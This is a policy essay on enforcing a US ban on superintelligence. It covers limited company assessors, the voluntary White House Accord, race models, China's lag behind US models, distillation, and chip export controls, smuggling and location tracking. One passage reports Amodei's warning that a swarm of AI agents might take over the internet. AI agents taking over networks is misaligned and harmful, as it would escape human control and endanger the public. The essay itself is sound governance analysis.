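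OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are too restrictive for enforcing a ban. The company chooses which employees Apollo's team can speak with, and it can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may report OpenAI's refusal (TheZvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

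These restrictions may be tolerable when the company and the assessors both want to find faults in a known model. They would be useless against managers hiding a forbidden one, who would leave the people working on it off the approved list. Inspectors enforcing a ban would need to choose whom to interview, see a complete record of computing jobs, and have enough time to review the evidence. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

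The federal government's main response has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of safeguards: internal controls, a company team that checks them, outside auditors, and a board committee that reads the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that it creates no legal duties and specifies no penalties. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the safeguards. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

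OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its assessors, so the document may have had some influence. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" more than two weeks before the signing, and the company delivered narrower access than that. The Accord also omits the slowdown that several AI leaders had called for in mid-September, as Nautilus reports.

Companies that agreed to slow down together might violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The case may well fail, since publicly supporting the same policy is not obviously a conspiracy. A statutory ban would remove most of the antitrust risk, because each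 company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. In this respect, a ban might be easier to sustain than a voluntary pause.

### How a domestic ban could fail

A company might keep a forbidden model for internal use, to run its business or design a stronger successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but the model still exists. The Sanders–Casar bill forbids development as well as deployment, but formal approval comes just before public deployment. Until then, the department would have to rely on its monitoring to enforce the ban.

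The government might also exempt itself. Sanders and Casar's summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" and lists no military exception. But American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the law would need to name federal agencies. The EU AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. Even without an exemption, a president who wanted a secret programme would control the prosecutors and could classify the evidence. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress could require inspectors with security clearances to report to its committees, but it would rely on officials to disclose a project that their superiors wanted to hide.

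Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. One reason to take the objection seriously is that companies could move abroad. But moving a frontier laboratory would be slow. The company would need a new data centre, a power supply, and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the United States could refuse to let it export the chips it already had. It would also have to persuade its staff to move.

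American law can still apply to some developers who move abroad to avoid a ban. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act punishes US citizens and companies for bribing foreign officials anywhere in the world, and since October 2022 export rules have restricted Americans from helping China make advanced chips. Congress could likewise forbid Americans to work on a banned system abroad. Such a law would be harder to enforce against foreign employees who went home, or against a new company with foreign owners and no American business.

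A company could also stay in the United States and train on rented chips in another country. Congress can make this illegal, and investigators could look for contracts, payments and large data transfers at the company's American offices. If the chips are rented from an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that the provider controls on foreign servers. If the provider is foreign, investigators may need help from its government to get the records or enter the data center. A small team could hide the rental behind a foreign shell company, although the payments for a frontier training run would total hundreds of millions of dollars and leave a trail.

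The United States needs no foreign consent to ban training in its own data centres, inspect them, cut off their power or imprison the people who run them. It needs other countries' help when the chips, records or suspects are abroad. Most extradition agreements cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so an American executive who fled to a country with no ban could probably stay there. If that country passed the same ban, existing extradition agreements might be enough to bring the executive back without a new treaty.

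## How rival countries respond when one country stops

Even a perfectly enforced US ban would leave developers in China free to continue. The main argument for a treaty is that a country that stops alone may simply hand the lead to a rival that builds the forbidden system anyway. Opponents of a ban cite the same risk as a reason not to stop. When several AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump described such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

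People who argue that rivals would carry on if one country stopped make two assumptions that may be wrong. They assume that each state would rather win the race than see everyone stop, and that followers would keep advancing at much the same speed without a leader.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two states each decide whether to stop below the capability threshold or continue past it. The numbers below show how much a state values each outcome in two versions of the game.

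| Own choice | Rival's choice | Value if winning is attractive | Value if the winner also fears the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 3 | 3 |
| Stop | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Stop | 4 | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, a state that continues alone gains military and economic dominance, which it values at 4. Continuing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both states therefore continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will stop still gains by continuing.

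Penalties can deter states from breaking a promise to stop. Suppose two states have made that promise, and each gets 3 if both keep it. A state that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught and 1 if it is, because both states then go back to racing. If the probability of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average, which is more than 3 unless *p* is at least 1/3. A harsher penalty makes up for weaker detection. If sanctions reduced the value of being caught to −2, a one-in-six chance of discovery would be enough.

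The basic penalty in this example needs no treaty, because the other state only has to resume its own work. The threat is credible because, once the rival is cheating, a state gets 1 by resuming and 0 by staying stopped. But domestic law has to allow the state to resume. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so Congress would have to repeal the law before the United States could carry out the threat. The state also has to discover the cheating in time. If it learns of a secret project after the system is finished, it gets 0 and the cheater keeps its 4.

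In the second version, the winner worries about losing control of what it has built and values continuing alone at only 2. A state now prefers to stop if its rival stops, and to continue if its rival continues. If the rival will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 3*q* and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Stopping is therefore at least as good as continuing if the state is at least 50% sure that its rival will stop. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, and both states can have reason to stop without the threat of penalties.

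The figures of 1/3 and 1/2 depend on invented numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table, warns readers not to rely on much beyond the order of the payoffs. People also disagree about the order. The paper rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks are weak evidence that governments would also stop if their rivals did. Governments care about military power as well as profit, and an executive risks little by supporting a pause that nobody expects.

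Both states also have to fear the system. If the United States has the payoffs of the second game and China has those of the first, China will continue whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will continue too. An American president who can't tell how Beijing sees the risk would need other evidence that China would stop.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a former technology executive in China, argues that the United States is chasing superintelligence while China concentrates on spreading practical AI through its economy. If so, the United States would risk less by stopping than the first game implies. But at least one Chinese company, Alibaba, openly pursues superintelligence, as Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. Graylin also accepts that the national security side of the competition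 is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How much caution a leader can afford

Besides choosing whether to stop or continue, states choose how carefully to develop AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which precautions slow a team down in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

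In a model of an AI race, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where μ measures how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

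The result changes when teams know how capable their rivals are. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 takes only 30% of the possible precautions, because any more would let the second team win by skipping precautions. A country with a long lead can therefore take some precautions without anyone's agreement and still win, and it can take more if its rival is less hostile. But the model doesn't include the option of stopping, and some team always finishes, so it describes the pressure on a leader better than it describes a ban.

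In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example with full enmity, knowing the rival's capability raises the average chance of disaster from one half to two thirds. But their teams choose once and can't react to each other, which limits what the result implies about monitoring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time and can each stop for good. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly, but they always stop eventually if it travels fast enough and each knows the other is rational. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster.

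Faster detection can also undermine an early halt in this model, because firms lose less by waiting for a rival to stop first. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable a rival is. A ban requires countries to know whether a rival has stopped, ideally without revealing much about its capabilities.

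In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, may either race or pace when it is intermediate, and always pace when it is high. The first two cases roughly correspond to the two versions of the game above. For example, suppose racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year and safety research advances at half the top speed of development. The firms then do better by pacing together than by racing together if racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of about 10% a year.

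Fudenberg and Koh think these results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, both firms know the risk, but governments disagree about whether it is negligible or enormous. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal AI models, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is already a practical problem, because American companies withhold models from the public.

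People may also race for reasons that the payoffs don't capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The unsafe option gave a higher immediate payoff but built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and participants' attitudes to risk. The participants were volunteers risking only their own payoff, not heads of government, but their fear of falling behind closely resembles the fear American officials express about China.

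### How far behind China is

MIRI guesses that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. That is close to the lag in Epoch AI's data, in which Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated in 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

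Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones fell in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. An index from the company Artificial Analysis puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives more weight to short programming jobs and work by AI agents, which are Kimi K3's strengths, so it is probably a worse guide to the general ability that a ban would limit. Graylin's estimate is two to three months.

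All these figures compare public models. American companies may have much stronger unreleased models, and they generally test models for longer before release, so the true gap is probably larger.

The estimates also measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. Lead time is how long China will take to reach America's present level, and it will be longer than that gap if China is advancing more slowly than America did. The July analysis projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026, although the same trend lines gave a backward-looking gap of only six months.

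Even then, China would only have caught up with the United States. To build a forbidden system, it would have to go further, with no country ahead of it. Suppose the threshold lies two years of progress beyond America's present models, at America's current pace, and China is seven months behind. If the United States carried on, it would cross the threshold in 24 months. If it stopped and China advanced at the same pace, China would cross in 31 months, so the American ban would delay the forbidden system by seven months. If China advanced at half that pace, it would need 62 months, and the delay would be more than three years.

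A six-month estimate of the delay makes sense if the follower moves about as fast as the leader did. China might move more slowly because it has fewer advanced chips. It might also move faster than expected if its models began to automate AI research, or if American researchers moved to China to continue their work. Because of these uncertainties, benchmark results alone can't establish how long the delay would be.

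### If followers advance by copying

The Substack essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese developers progress mainly by imitating American models, slowing American companies could slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. Its author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

Companies can imitate a stronger model by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and had greatly shortened their development times. According to the advisory, the companies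 had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024.

The advisory is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but it doesn't show how capable the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of its details are also puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI's data, R1 was released in January 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 for later versions, but not for the original R1.

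The advisory also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out only 37 days after Fable 5. That may have been long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, but pre-training a model of that size takes weeks or months. Moonshot must already have had most of what it needed, whether from its own research or from earlier American models.

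Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Graylin defends the industry more fully, pointing out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models. The American company Cursor built a coding model by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A count of papers is weak evidence of who could lead at the frontier, but even *America First* acknowledges that American laboratories have adopted important techniques from Chinese ones.

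Chinese developers probably depend on American models for part of their progress but could continue without them. Distillation is most useful for catching up, because a leader that has stopped produces no new answers to learn from. In the example above, if China caught up by copying in seven months and then continued at half America's pace, it would cross the threshold after 55 months, so the American ban would have delayed the forbidden system by 31 months. That delay could be very valuable to people who want time for safety research, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants a permanent ban.

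*America First* also raises the possibility of American companies slowing their public releases while continuing to improve their internal models. This would preserve the American lead and give followers less to copy. But it would ban only release, so the danger that supporters of a ban fear would remain inside American laboratories.

### Slowing down while China continues

Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, oppose a ban on new American data centres and call it "unilateral disarmament". They argue that it would weaken the economy and the armed forces, while companies could still pursue superintelligence with existing chips or build abroad. But they favour a country banning superintelligence itself without waiting for others. They think nobody can control such a system, so a country gives up nothing useful by refusing to build one. If they are right, the value of continuing alone in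 the game would fall to 0 or less.

A one-country ban on superintelligence is harder to distinguish from the disarmament that ControlAI opposes once it is written as an enforceable law, because the law has to restrict the chips and training runs that might lead to a superintelligence. The two become more alike as the threshold falls. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would do little harm to the United States at first, but the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would rule out new models of a kind that companies and armies already use.

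Leahy and Alfour would impose those restrictions through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. No country would have to stop alone, but all of them could continue while they wait. Legislatures could do the same without a treaty by passing laws that come into force when named rivals adopt equivalent ones. Each government would still need a way to check that the others were applying their laws.

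In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", which is milder than a ban. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months if researchers didn't slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Almost 1,400 employees of frontier companies also signed a statement calling for the tools that pacing would require (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

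Under Amodei's plan, independent evaluators inside the companies could check whether the companies were keeping to the pace. Leicht and Singer point out that the industry would first have to agree on what to measure, such as a model's capabilities or the computing power a company devotes to new systems. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht thought Trump was uninterested and Congress was unlikely to act in time.

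Amodei wrote that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States could preserve its lead while companies slowed down.

Beijing responded mainly to the restrictions. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei expected China to cooperate eventually while openly trying to slow it down and widen the American lead.

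Xiang identifies a real drawback. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how cautious a leader can be depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Restrictions on China may lengthen the American lead, but if they doubled both the lead and the enmity, the United States could be no more cautious than before. The restrictions might still be worthwhile if China was already so hostile that they barely changed its attitude.

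Singer thinks Beijing's rejection reflects its present rivalry with Washington and may not last. China's position could change if its own companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their models. Such evidence might lower the value Chinese leaders place on winning the race from 4 to 2. American companies could provide some of that evidence by sharing the results of their safety tests, without waiting for a treaty.

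## Denying advanced chips to developers abroad

If the United States stopped alone, the length of the delay would depend on how fast China could continue, and China needs advanced chips to continue. Withholding those chips is the strongest tool a government has without a treaty, because it affects developers outside its jurisdiction without their government's consent. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. To enforce a ban, the controls would have to go further and keep every rival below a fixed threshold.

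### Where the supply chain narrows

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them by projecting patterns of light onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that can print with it. TSMC then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten find that TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors and that no other company can do comparable packaging at a similar scale.

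Because only a handful of factories make AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production if tracking failed. But they consider only technical feasibility, not whether Taiwan would agree to close its most valuable factories. Their plan would also shut down any factory that outsiders can't track, and doing that in China would take Beijing's consent or force. An informal coalition could do less, but still a great deal, since the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea need nobody else's permission to stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to China.

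### How American law reaches foreign goods

American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the country, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American machines, so TSMC may need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. The rule still applies after another foreign company builds the chip into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its authority over more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign company that breaks these rules risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

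Washington has still needed help from other governments. American officials can't search a Dutch factory or a Malaysian warehouse on their own authority, and frequent use of the rule gives foreign suppliers a reason to redesign their products without American parts. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission for EUV exports to China since Trump's first term. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on less advanced machines, and later that year Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports under their own laws. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own control list in 2025. South Korea's two memory makers have an extra reason to comply, because they need American permission to import equipment for their factories in China.

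A ban could use an informal coalition like this one, but some of its members joined reluctantly. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, contends that the 2022 controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch bear a large share of the cost. A pending American bill, the Match Act, would have officials negotiate with allies for a period and then impose the restrictions on their companies even if they object. Under the bill, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Threats like this may hold the coalition together for longer, but they also show how little binds it. If the Dutch government alone changed its mind, China could buy EUV machines.

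### Licensed sales to China

American policy has changed more often than the supply chain. BIS tightened its rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In January 2026 BIS went from presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 (roughly an H100 with more and faster memory) to judging applications case by case.

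H200 exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s. At half their rated speed, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week.

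Beijing kept most of the American-licensed H200 chips out of mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under the American licenses but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

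China got fewer American chips in 2026 than Washington was willing to sell, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic ones. A ban couldn't rely on Beijing's preference. The Commerce Department can block or allow these exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so one president can undo another's policy. The AI Overwatch Act, another pending bill, would give Congress a larger role and block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

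### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The low end comes from adding up the chips that indictments and investigative reports describe as diverted or missing. The higher figures allow for undetected smuggling, so they depend on a judgement about how much investigators miss.

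Other methods partly check that range. CNAS, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Sellers who gave figures reported an average stock of about 400 or 1,200 chips, depending on the product, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some sellers may have been lying or listing the same stock, and large buyers probably don't shop on public websites.

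Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records instead. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An indictment from September 2026 gives a price of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. At that price, if each server held eight chips, the $3.2 billion gap for Malaysia alone would buy about 90,000 H100s.

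That indictment accuses the owner of a California company of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of hardware to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). In a larger case, a contractor pleaded guilty in October over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say the contractor helped deceive a Commerce Department inspector about equipment that had already gone to China (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The government has charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). The cases show that investigators can trace large shipments, but often a year or more after the chips have left, by which time the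 buyer could have finished training a banned system.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, a practice that until recently looked legal. American rules from 2023 barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

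Under a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts giving a Chinese company access above the limit. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

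At half their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and 43 years to reach 10^27. So if the rule works, it would stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing power abroad for a frontier training run, although several smaller rentals could still support fine-tuning. Enforcement depends on data centre operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers. A strong state can evidently get some inspection abroad through pressure alone. BIS says it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia has announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use.

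However, the rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. A court might conclude that BIS does not have that authority without the bill.

### What China can make itself

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 AI chips. Huawei rates the 950PR at about half the speed of an Nvidia H100 on low-precision calculations, so 750,000 of them would equal about 380,000 H100s on paper. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models, and it would probably do worse at training them. Broadcom,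 which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese factories have struggled to make advanced chips in large numbers because they can't buy EUV machines. They instead use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose each layer several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites an analysis in which a large Huawei system needed about twice as much wafer area and memory as a comparable Nvidia system. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

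Chinese chipmakers hope to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years, according to Chan. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Anthropic is more skeptical of China's progress, citing an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, but the production figures above also put Huawei far behind.

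### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide a way to detect whether an advanced chip has gone to a forbidden country, such as an inspection, a company's own statement or an electronic location check. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software.

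An electronic check can put an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server by timing the chip's reply. For example, a server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses a secret key to compute a reply that no other chip could give. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes four milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Slow cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer.

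The check only gives a maximum distance, so it can't identify the building or reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border. If somebody extracted the secret key, a different computer could answer in the chip's place. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, or it may be broken or in a box. Confirming a chip's location doesn't identify its user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass while it trained a model for a company in Beijing. The check is most useful for helping inspectors choose which shipments to investigate. It would also make inspectors harder to fool with substitute servers, which couldn't answer for the missing chips.

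Inspections can catch problems that a signal would miss, but they need the host country's permission. Singapore gave permission in June 2025, when its police joined American agents in checking Megaspeed, a company the United States suspects of diverting chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version of the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner could move evidence beforehand if the dates were predictable. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements.

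The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law. None of them would add location checks to chips already in China or to chips China makes.

### Have the controls worked?

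Supporters of the controls point to how much less computing power China has. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It also estimated that the controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs by about 60%, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. By these estimates, American companies could buy about 6.4 times as much computing power (4 × 1.6). They could still have bought four times as much without the extra cost, so lower spending explains more of the gap than higher prices do. But the controls may also have reduced spending by leaving Chinese companies with fewer chips to buy.

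Anthropic offers more direct evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have called the shortage a main constraint and blamed export controls for it. They have little reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, except perhaps to persuade Washington to relax them.

Critics reply that the controls gave China a stronger reason to build its own industry while its models stayed a few months behind. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Domestic chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. That change exaggerates China's progress, because domestic companies gain market share whenever foreign chips leave the market, even if they make few chips themselves. Beijing had also begun subsidising the industry years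 before 2022. The controls probably still accelerated the effort, since Chinese AI companies had little reason to adopt worse chips while they could buy Nvidia's.

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is limited evidence against the controls. Chinese developers were smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so the gap doesn't show how they would fare if the United States closed those routes. Anthropic predicts an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States closes them.

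### Holding a rival below a threshold

Under a ban, the absolute amount of computing power China has matters, whereas supporters of an American lead care about the amount relative to the United States. The table shows how long different numbers of chips, running at half their rated speed, would take to reach three totals of computation. The highest, 10^29 FLOP, is 200 times Grok 4's total and represents a forbidden system that needs far more computation than today's models.

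| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on unlicensed rental abroad | 750 | 5 months | 43 years | 4,300 years |
| Largest H200 allowance for one Chinese company | 100,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 4 hours | 18 days | 5 years |
| All chips in China at the end of 2025 (implied by Epoch AI's median) | 2 million | Under 2 hours | 6 days | 19 months |

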